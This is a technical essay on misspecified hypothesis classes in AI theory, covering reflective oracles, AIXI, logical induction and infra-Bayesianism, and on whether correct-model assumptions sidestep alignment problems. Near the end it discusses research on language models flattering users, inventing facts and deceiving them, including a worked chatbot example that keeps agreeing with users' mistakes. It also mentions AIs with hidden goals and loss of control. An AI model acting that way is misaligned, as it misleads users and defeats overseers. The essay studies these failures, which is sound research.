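No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. A program can produce a series of provisional answers that converge on the true ones, though nobody can tell how close they are at any point. Their construction keeps a table of rough answers to the first k queries. It checks the table for contradictions by running each program for k steps, then adds another query and refines the answers. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries a different table. An agent that had to act by a deadline would rely on provisional answers of unknown accuracy.

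The players must also share one reflective oracle, because a player with a different one could follow a strategy that is not in the others' class. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is a lot to assume about a human and an AI system, or about AI systems from rival companies.

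Even with a grain of truth, Bayesian players may fail to learn if they do not know the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher who always repeats heads, heads, tails and a mismatcher who always shows heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the time, and either player could win every round by changing strategy. But each player's prior makes it nearly certain that any change would lead to zero reward forever, so neither player tests that belief.

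Thompson sampling avoids this trap by making players explore. Each player draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that hypothesis over a long stretch, and then draws again. In any computable game, if all players do this, the probability that a given player's strategy is nearly a best response tends to 1. However, a best response here is only the best a player can still do. A player whose first move left it with permanently low payoffs would meet this standard, because no later move could raise them.

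Wyeth and colleagues (2025) prove that when the players know the rules and repeat the same game, ordinary Bayesian players come close to a Nash equilibrium without Thompson sampling. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up randomizing about evenly. This is surprising because a Bayesian always has an optimal deterministic strategy, but it is possible because such strategies need not belong to the class.

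*General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a short technical note, applies the 2016 result to assistance games, under conditions it calls "arguably very strong". It also discusses how to ensure that the equilibrium is a good one. Suppose a human and a robot earn 1 if both go left, 10 if both go right, and nothing if they go different ways. Both going left is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, but it earns them only a tenth of what they would get by both going right.

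### AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program of length ℓ bits gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start out more probable. At each step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the programs that fit what it has seen so far.

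AIXI is not one of the programs in its own hypothesis class, because no program can make its forecasts. Any computable predictor can be used to compute a sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor gives the first n symbols of this sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n), which shrinks to zero. If the sequence had a nonzero prior weight, its probability could never fall below that weight, so the predictor gives it no weight. A predictor that covers all computable sequences, as AIXI's does, must therefore be uncomputable. This means that a world containing AIXI, or a second AIXI, is not among AIXI's hypotheses.

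In any world, AIXI's forecasts lose at most a fixed amount compared with those of any computable predictor, so according to Demski and Garrabrant, AIXI does not simply assume a computable world. However, the known results about how well AIXI acts do require the true environment to be in the class of environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant's main concern is that AIXI has to be much larger than any environment it can learn about, whereas Emmy is smaller than the world she has to learn about.

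The most direct way to embed AIXI is to treat its own actions as more data to predict. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses this variant, called joint AIXI. Joint AIXI assumes that a single program generates both its actions and its observations. This assumption is false because joint AIXI chooses the actions and is not computable. Wyeth and Hutter therefore allow the actions to be any sequence, including one an adversary picked.

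They prove that joint AIXI can then fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each observation just repeats the last action as a 0 or a 1. For some sequences of actions, its confidence in the next repetition never converges to 1. Part of the cause is that some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next symbol add up to less than 1. If joint AIXI rescales them to add up to 1 at every step, it learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. It is not known whether rescaling also works for environments with randomness, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences of actions that make it fail.

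Reflective AIXI avoids this difficulty by giving AIXI and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, which puts AIXI back inside its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent approach to embeddedness. Reflective AIXI can be limit-computable, a stronger result than anyone has proved for AIXI itself. However, Wyeth and Hutter consider its main limitation serious, because it still describes an agent with unlimited computing power, and it is unclear what self-improvement would mean for such an agent.

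### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues go further and let each hypothesis describe a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. Such an agent can treat its choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an AI system play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability q expects 2q from cooperating and 3 − 2q from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 3/4. In standard game theory, both copies would defect.

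The paper proves that, with a reflective oracle, a universe containing several of these agents belongs to the agents' own hypothesis class, as long as the rest of that universe is computable with the oracle. The agents' forecasts therefore converge to the truth, and each agent's policy becomes nearly optimal according to its own beliefs. These beliefs may still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so two similar agents might not cooperate.

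The paper also introduces a more specialised oracle that answers questions only about the agents' own combined forecast. Programs that never produce an output contribute nothing to this forecast, so the oracle has no leftover probability to assign arbitrarily. However, all the agents must start with the same prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only approximately, over a finite number of steps.

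The agents still converge if they plan further ahead and more accurately over time, but they may not if they always plan the same number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues construct a prior and a computable environment in which such an agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though its prior has a grain of truth. The example also applies to Self-AIXI, an earlier variant that looks one step ahead and predicts its own later actions instead of planning them.

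### Knowing the laws but not their consequences

The argument from size does not rule out that a small agent could know the exact laws and starting conditions of its world. Its hypothesis class would then contain the truth. But Demski and Garrabrant explain that, for a Bayesian, knowing something usually means also knowing all its consequences. A real agent may know all the rules of arithmetic without knowing whether a particular thousand-digit number has an even number of prime factors. They call this logical uncertainty.

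To apply Bayes' rule, an agent needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. If it cannot work out what a hypothesis implies, it does not know how strongly an observation supports that hypothesis. Having the true hypothesis among its candidates is then of little use, because the agent may be unable to tell that that hypothesis predicts the evidence well.

The agent could instead put probabilities on logical statements and update them whenever it proves something, but its prior would again be misspecified. By an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, such as arithmetic. The agent's prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis about mathematics, and its beliefs can swing wildly as it proves more theorems, instead of settling.

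A common test of rational belief is that nobody can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. An agent that does not know all the consequences of its beliefs fails this test, because someone who has calculated further can always take its money. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, relaxes the test to cover only bets that can be found by a quick calculation. It treats beliefs as prices in a betting market, where no quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt to do for mathematical uncertainty what AIXI's prior does for uncertainty about the environment.

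### Identifying what one cannot simulate

In a comment on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a reader questions whether a learner must be able to simulate the truth. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every graph (a set of points with lines between some of them). The learner considers two hypotheses. Either the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, or it is the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs. But the learner can ask about a graph of 50 points in which every pair is connected. If the answer is 50, the first hypothesis is true, and if it is 1, the second is.

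The example shows that a learner can identify a process it cannot simulate, but the learner must be able to choose an easy question. If the graphs arrived at random, with each pair of points connected half the time, each number would appear as often under one function as under the other. The learner would then have to do the infeasible computation to tell the functions apart. Even after identifying the right function, it could not predict the number for most large graphs, just as an agent can know the laws of physics but not their consequences.

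A reply to the comment accepts the point but calls it "mostly immaterial", because such cases are rare outside contrived examples. For realizability to hold in the real world, designers would need a hypothesis class that they can specify in practice, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. The reply says this is extremely implausible but offers no proof. Anyone who disagrees would have to describe such a class.

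## Infra-Bayesianism and guarantees from partial models

An agent smaller than the world it is part of has to act on hypotheses that leave something out. Low regret in every environment of a broad class doesn't guarantee that the agent will do reasonably well outside the class. David Matolcsi's essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple counterexample.

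Suppose an agent has a good action, which gives a loss of 0, and a bad action, which gives a loss of 1. After each action it observes a 0 or a 1. Its hypothesis class consists of bandits, which are environments where the probability of each observation depends only on the action just taken. The agent takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on). After the first break in the pattern, it takes the good action forever.

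This policy has very low regret on the whole class. If each observation is a fair coin flip, the agent takes the bad action only twice on average, and no other bandit raises the average above about 2.2. But if the observations alternate, the agent takes the bad action on every turn for the rest of its life.

A larger class that includes two-state machines would rule out this failure, since such a machine can produce alternating observations. But another policy could fail on a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square number above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. No environment with finitely many states is likely to produce this sequence for long, so the failure hardly affects the policy's regret on a class of such environments. Matolcsi considers these policies contrived and does not argue that training would produce one. The examples show only that low regret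 inside a class does not guarantee good behaviour outside it.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0, while the others may follow a process too complex for any agent to model. A Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to those other bits. Averaging over many hypotheses does not avoid this, because an average of probability distributions is itself a single distribution. Since a Bayesian agent can only use hypotheses that it can compute, it is certain that the world is no more complex than they are, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief".

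Some Bayesian learners would find the rule anyway. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, which predicts from a prior like AIXI's. If every second bit is the same, its forecasts for those bits converge to the truth whatever the other bits are. But Solomonoff induction, like AIXI, is uncomputable, and when Matolcsi wrote in 2023, nobody knew whether the result still held if the predictable bits occasionally broke the pattern.

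To leave something open, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis uses a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set includes every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its own boundary. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members, so it has Knightian uncertainty about which one is right. It values a reward f at its expected value under the least favourable member of the set K:

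E_K[f] = min E_P[f], with the minimum over all P in K.

It then chooses the option with the highest such value. Infra-Bayesians call the imaginary opponent who picks the least favourable distribution "Murphy". Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes this opponent as just a mathematical way to express caution about uncertainty that has no probabilities. Requiring the set of distributions to be convex doesn't change the minimum, because the expected value of a mixture always lies between those of its components.

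Credal sets are older than infra-Bayesianism, and Kosoy introduces them with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. If the prize is $100, a Bayesian's values for the bets on red and black must add up to $100, so they cannot both be below $50. An agent whose credal set allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 values each bet on the second urn at $40.

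### A bet against a predictor

Worst-case evaluation is useful when something in the world can predict the agent. An example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses two yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega knows both answers and how the agent would reply to each question, and it chooses which question to ask. The agent can decline to bet. If it bets, it wins $1.10 for a correct reply and loses $1 for a wrong one.

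Bob is a Bayesian who thinks he has an even chance on either question. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 per round, so he bets. But whenever there is a question that Bob would get wrong, Omega asks that one. Bob wins only if he would be right on both, which has a probability of 1/4, so his average result is

1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 per round.

Bob has beliefs about which question Omega will ask, but he assumes that the correct answer does not depend on his reply. If he noticed that the answer was usually no when Omega asked the first question, he would start replying no. Omega would then start asking that question when the answer was yes.

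Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every way Omega's choice could depend on the answers. If she would bet on both questions, the worst case is −0.475, and if she would bet on only one, it is −0.5. Declining is worth 0, so she declines.

If Omega actually chose at random, Ingrid's caution would lose her 0.05 per round. Even against the real Omega, someone with a coin that Omega could not predict would gain 0.05 per round by replying at random, since half the replies would be right. Infra-Bayesian theory usually does not give the agent such a coin. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, in which Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy first presented the theory, treats a random number generator as part of the environment, because it may be biased or insecure.

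### Laws, regret and learnability

In infra-Bayesianism, a law is a hypothesis about the effects of actions. In the simplest case, it assigns each action a credal set over outcomes. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call a law true if the real distribution of outcomes always belongs to the credal set for the action taken, so several laws can be true at once. The real distribution can change from turn to turn and depend on everything the agent has done so far.

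The value of a law M is the expected reward per turn that an agent who knew the law could secure against Murphy:

V(M) = max over actions a of ( min over P in M(a) of E_P[reward] )

The regret of a policy under M after T turns is the largest possible value of

T · V(M) − (the policy's expected total reward)

over all environments in which M is true.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot-machine arms. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change at every step. These constraints form a law with a value of 0.4, which an agent can secure by always pulling the second arm. If the first arm pays 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, that agent earns an average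 of 0.3 less per turn than it could, but it still has no regret under this law.

Adding a more favourable true law to the agent's class can improve the guarantee. If the class also contained the law that the first arm pays at least 60 per cent of the time, and this was true, an agent with low regret under both laws would have to earn nearly 0.6 per turn. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on the whole class does at least about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees.

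A class of laws, like a class of environments, is learnable if an agent's regret can become negligible under every member of the class. Matolcsi explains why this is possible when each law gives a fixed credal set for each action. The agent mostly takes the action with the best average result so far, and tries the others less and less often but never stops trying them. Murphy knows the agent's policy and can make a poor action look good, but only by giving the agent good results from it. If those results become worse than what the best action guarantees, the agent switches.

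Kosoy has proved a similar theorem for laws with hidden states. It requires that there are finitely many states and that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does. A Bayesian agent learns any countable learnable class if its prior leaves out no member of the class, and this theorem also carries over to infra-Bayesian agents and laws.

### Why the agent must remember what did not happen

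An agent also has to update its credal set when it observes something. The obvious way is to update each distribution separately by Bayes' rule and keep the resulting set. Diffractor and Vanessa use a small example to show that this can make an agent stop recognizing its own best plan.

A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, it earns 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says, but if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so two plans are worth comparing:

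| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the flip, the best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin shows heads. Heads had probability 1/2 in both environments, so after separate Bayesian updates the agent is still uncertain between them. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

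The separate updates discard the reward that the agent would have earned if the coin had shown tails. That reward contributed 0.5 to the plan's value in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent keeps these amounts as offsets, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent keeps to its plan and says "tails".

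In general, an infra-Bayesian agent therefore works with pairs (λP, b), where P is a distribution, λ is a weight and b is the offset. A pair values a reward f at λ · E_P[f] + b. Aryal and colleagues write the update on an observation L as

(λP, b) → (λP·L, b + λ · E_P[(1 − L) · f])

where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others. The first part of the new pair keeps only the histories that are still possible, and the offset gains the expected reward from those that are not. The agent then rescales all the pairs together so that a certain reward of 0 is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1. With only one pair, this rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

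Branches that did not happen also matter when something predicts the agent's behavior. In the Filan interview, Kosoy describes a game in which Omega flips a coin, asks the agent for $100 on heads, and pays it $1 million on tails, but only if it would have paid on heads. An agent that pays on heads gains $499,950 on average, but an agent that ignores the tails branch after seeing heads will refuse. Kosoy says infra-Bayesianism gives the right answer in a large class of such problems, and the original essay describes the further machinery this requires.

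### When a partial law is enough

An infra-Bayesian agent still needs a kind of realizability, since some law in its class must be both true and informative enough to give a useful guarantee. The law that allows anything to happen is true in every world, but it guarantees nothing better than the worst possible outcome.

Matolcsi shows that under an incomplete law, the policy that fails on the square-free sequence can have no extra regret from that failure. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the agent loses 3 each time it observes a 1, in addition to losing 1 for the bad action, and that it knows its actions do not affect the observations. If the only law allows any observations, Murphy can show a 1 on every turn, and the agent loses 3 per turn. To trigger the failure, Murphy would have to show many 0s, which would make the total loss lower.

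Now add a law under which every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, while the other bits can be anything. This law is true of the square-free sequence, since no multiple of 4 or 9 is square-free. A machine with finitely many states can keep track of it. Two-thirds of all positions are multiples of neither number, and about 61 per cent are square-free, which gives the following costs per turn:

| What Murphy shows | Observations | Bad action | Total |
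|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every position | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 except at multiples of 4 and 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The exact square-free sequence | 1.82 | 1 | 2.82 |

The new law forbids the first row. Murphy then does best by producing the exact sequence and triggering the failure, so the agent loses 2.82 per turn. An agent that always took the good action would lose at most 2. The policy therefore has high regret under the new law. An agent with low regret under that law cannot have this failure, even though none of its laws predicts the whole sequence.

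The guarantee is looser than one from a correct model. In the square-free world, the agent's average cost must be at most about 2, and the observations account for 1.82 of that, so the agent could still take the bad action on about 18 per cent of turns. A law that also covered every twenty-fifth bit would reduce this to about 10 per cent.

According to Matolcsi, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a class of laws might be small enough for an agent to handle and still contain a good enough approximation to any environment the agent is likely to meet. Nobody has described such a class for the real world, and Matolcsi doubts that theory will help much in finding one.

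### Regret bounds and robust decision processes

The learnability theorems don't bound how long learning takes. Kosoy gives a rate for some kinds of laws and illustrates it with a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, depending on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and the city cannot predict which they will choose. The law fixes only the expected total number of trips. Over N days, the regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows roughly as √N, so average regret per day shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The city learns to do about as well as the best fixed setting of the lights would if drivers always made the worst choices the law allows.

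The theorem requires each law to consist of linear equations about expected outcomes. Kosoy reports that laws stated as inequalities, such as a minimum expected reward for an action, often have poor regret bounds if the agent observes only its rewards.

In the traffic example, nothing carries over from one day to the next except through the drivers' behaviour. Researchers usually model environments with states as Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the agent's action determine a probability distribution over the next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces each of these distributions with a set of distributions, from which nature can choose at every step. Researchers have studied such models since at least 2005, looking for policies that do well against nature's worst choices.

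A robust decision process is therefore much like a single law. Most work on learning in such processes assumes that each set is a ball of distributions around a centre of a known kind, and that the agent trains in an environment where nature always picks the centre. Appel and Kosoy say the usual motive is to train an agent in a simulation and then use it in the physical world. This assumes that the simulation is accurate. In their setting, the agent starts with a class of robust decision processes and learns from direct experience of the real environment. Aryal and colleagues add that robust decision processes do not use the infra-Bayesian update and typically assume that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy.

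For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can keep its regret to about

H · √(S³ · A · T)

if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The class consists of all robust decision processes of that size in which the reward an agent can secure per episode is at most 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, the new bound comes to about 707 · √T. Since regret can never exceed 1 per episode, the bound is informative only after about 500,000 episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient one could achieve regret proportional to √T.

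The general method behind the result works like a prediction market. Each law has a bettor who profits if the law is true and the market's forecasts are far from it. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates the agent's reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than that total, so none can profit forever, and the market's forecasts must come close to every true law. For a finite class of laws, the bound on total forecasting error grows only with the logarithm of the number of laws, much as it does for a Bayesian.

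### Unexplained good luck

Matolcsi's main objection is about good luck that the agent's laws don't explain. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand but has no laws about anything else, so it expects the worst from the rest of the world. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, which together are worth more to it than avoiding a burn.

Murphy would never allow this good luck, because even if it misled the agent into touching the stove, the burn would hurt the agent less than the luck had helped it. A policy's regret depends only on the worst case, so a policy can touch the stove after such luck and still have low regret under the stove law.

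If the stove law is true, an agent with low regret still earns about as much total reward as the law guarantees, because the burns only offset lucky gains above that amount. But the agent is no longer guaranteed to avoid the stove. This matters if designers want an agent to refrain from a particular act, since good results elsewhere could offset the act's effect on total reward.

One possible repair is to add laws under which the stove always burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most some fixed amount. Matolcsi objects that such a law must specify the period to average over. If the period is a fixed number of turns, a world in which good and bad stretches keep getting longer will eventually violate the law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on how heavily the agent discounts the future, which would undermine the definition of learnability. To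 test a law under which the stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent would have to spend half its life touching the stove.

In comments on the essay, Kosoy replies that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, which learning requires, and that scientists who played with chemicals may once have looked foolish too. Matolcsi answers that this agent has already burned its hand many times, and that a change in the weather should not affect what it has learned. Kosoy accepts that low regret does not rule out touching the stove, but expects a natural learning algorithm to do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile.

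Kosoy then looks for a stricter requirement that would rule it out. Kosoy proposes that the agent should converge to a policy that would remain optimal if the environment were slightly noisy, but soon withdraws the idea because two laws can both be true without any policy being optimal for both. Kosoy ends by tentatively suggesting that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that the stove always burns, so the agent may have to touch it occasionally. This is reasonable for a stove, but it would not be reassuring if a single touch were fatal.

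Kosoy is also more optimistic than Matolcsi about finding a suitable prior. Deep learning uses simple algorithms that work across many domains, and Kosoy takes this as evidence that a prior can be both broad and tractable.

Choosing the optimal policy for a prior, instead of any policy with low regret, does not fully solve the problem either. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent's observations spell out a message in Morse code that promises a long run of rewards if the agent keeps taking an action that is otherwise bad for it. The message is false, and another one follows. If the agent's prior contains laws under which such messages are true but hardly any other laws that would produce them, the agent can keep acting on them for a substantial part of its life. This applies to both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. Matolcsi thinks that a prior favouring simple laws might prevent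 it.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Every ordinary environment is a law whose credal sets each have a single member, so the two environments in which the agent's first move leads to permanent bliss or permanent misery also form an unlearnable class of laws. The learnability theorems avoid such cases by assuming that the agent can always recover. Matolcsi writes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when some mistakes may be fatal or otherwise irreversible.

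Worst-case evaluation helps if the danger is part of a single law. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about whether a lever is deadly will treat it as deadly. But suppose the agent's class of laws contains one under which the lever is deadly and another under which pulling it is the only way to earn anything. To have low regret under both, the agent would have to learn which is true, and pulling the lever may be the only way to learn that.

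### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it in a simple environment with a trap. The agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, these rewards are the only payoffs. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also carries a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000.

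The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The table shows the results for the infra-Bayesian agent and greedy Bayesians, which always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
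|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Regret here is measured against an agent that knows everything about its world. The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with the right prior. Exploring by Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which had a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

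In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in a safe world. It could not learn that the world was safe, because the worse arm behaves the same in safe and unsafe worlds.

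The same figures suggest that a Bayesian would not have needed a very accurate prior. If α is the probability of a risky world, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 10α per pull and the other is worth 0.3. A greedy Bayesian that knew which arm was which would therefore avoid the higher-reward arm if α was above 4 per cent. The Bayesian with the wrong prior did badly because it started with α at 1 per cent.

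Aryal and colleagues call the wrong prior misspecified, but every agent's hypothesis class included the risky worlds. The experiment therefore tests a bad prior over a class that contains the truth. It does not test whether an infra-Bayesian agent can cope with a world that none of its detailed hypotheses describes, which is the problem the theory was meant to solve. An agent that had never considered the trap would have had no reason to avoid it, even if it evaluated the worst case.

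The agent also solves a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. The agent follows the optimal policy, taking only the closed box if the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent, but it knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start. The implementation covers only stateless decisions with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret bounds are still linear, so average regret per turn need not shrink as the agent gains experience.

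## Whether assuming a correct model sets aside the hardest problems

*Infra-Bayesianism* starts from a complaint about other theories. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes the case where the truth lies outside the hypothesis class as relevant to various important alignment scenarios. A stronger version of the complaint is that assistance games and causal incentive analysis set aside the hardest problems. The argument has four premises:

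1. The theorems need a correct model.
2. A powerful agent in the open world will not have one.
3. The worst failures come from the gap between the model and the world.
4. We can learn little about those failures from a theorem that assumes there is no gap.

Theorems differ in how much of the model must be correct, and those about keeping an AI under control tend to require the most. The log-loss bound doesn't require a correct model, but it covers only forecasts. The proof that there is no incentive without a path in the causal diagram requires only that the arrows missing from the diagram are truly absent. Carey and Everitt's shutdown theorem requires a robot that has already learned the human's values.

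### Whether a powerful agent could have a correct model

Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent cannot hold a full model of a world that contains it. Skalse and Abate make a similar claim about models of human behaviour, writing that it will never be realistic to expect one entirely free of misspecification.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with proofs of safety relative to a mathematical model of the world, which requires a sufficiently accurate model. They point out that in many scenarios where people lose control of an AI, the AI reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only in a world predictable enough to model. They conclude that if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models can exist.

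This shows less than their proposal requires. An AI with a harmful plan needs to predict only the parts of the world that the plan depends on, but a proof of safety has to cover every harmful plan. People may also be unable to read the AI's own model.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the system's task. This answer is good for an autopilot but weaker for an AI that does open-ended research. They acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

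### Whether the worst failures come from the gap

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that assuming a correct model does set aside the hardest problems. In their view, language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive people because this behavior is rational under a wrong model of the world.

The Berk–Nash equilibrium, an idea from economics, applies to an agent whose behaviour determines what data it sees. As in Berk's theorem, the agent settles on the hypothesis closest to those data. It then does whatever is best under that hypothesis. If it was already behaving that way, its behaviour is in equilibrium.

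For example, suppose a chatbot can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Users approve of 60 per cent of agreements and 70 per cent of corrections, but under all the chatbot's hypotheses, approval is 20 points lower for corrections than for agreements. The chatbot agrees, sees 60 per cent approval and concludes that corrections would get 40. Its forecasts of approval for the responses it gives are exactly right, so it has no reason to change. Even if users approved of 90 per cent of corrections, it would still agree, because agreeing is better under every hypothesis it has.

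Other wrong models make the chatbot cycle between agreeing and correcting. Suppose the approval rates for agreeing and for correcting are both 40 per cent, but the chatbot believes that they add up to 100. After a long run of agreeing, it expects 60 per cent approval for corrections, so it starts correcting. Once it has corrected more often than it has agreed, it expects more approval for agreeing and switches back.

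Xu and colleagues conclude that designers have to change what a system can believe, and that adjusting rewards is not enough. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and report that safe behaviour occurred only in narrow ranges of reward settings, as their theory predicts.

The experiments show that these models behave as a misspecified agent would, but other causes could produce the same behaviour. If users reward flattery, a chatbot with a perfect model of its users will flatter them. Xu and colleagues' account of sycophancy includes biased feedback as well as a wrong model. Their method also requires the analyst to know how the feedback is actually generated, so the correct-model assumption now applies to the analyst instead of the agent.

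*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, finds that errors can also enter through a system's observations, its memory, or how it evaluates and carries out plans. Accurate prediction alone therefore does not make a system safe.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace the main danger to unintended goals that training produces. An AI with such goals might understand the world very well, which would make it more dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant don't hold the third premise in its simple form either. They worry that developers with confused concepts of agency will not understand the systems they build, and they write that they are not imagining AI systems that cause trouble by being "bad at world-modeling".

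The premise is more plausible if misspecification includes errors in the designers' model of the AI. An AI with a hidden goal then counts as a case of misspecification, because its designers wrongly believe it has the goal they intended. But infra-Bayesianism addresses a different problem, and a better hypothesis class for the AI would not correct the designers' error.

### What an idealisation can leave out

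Defenders of the theorems mostly dispute the fourth premise. Every science simplifies, and the simple case usually comes first. Demski and Garrabrant defend their own idealisations by imagining a programmer who complains that nobody could run a theorist's abstract model. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also matters for programs people can run, not to be run itself.

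They caution that an idealisation can make a model "too dissimilar from the phenomenon we are interested in". A theory that ignores friction predicts quite well how fast a sledge goes down an icy hill, but is useless for predicting where it will stop.

The same distinction applies to assistance games. The off-switch game shows that a robot might have an incentive to let a human stop it because the human's decision carries information. That explanation still holds under the simplification. But if the question is whether people could correct a robot after its designers made a mistake, assuming that Θ contains the true θ removes much of what the theory was supposed to study.

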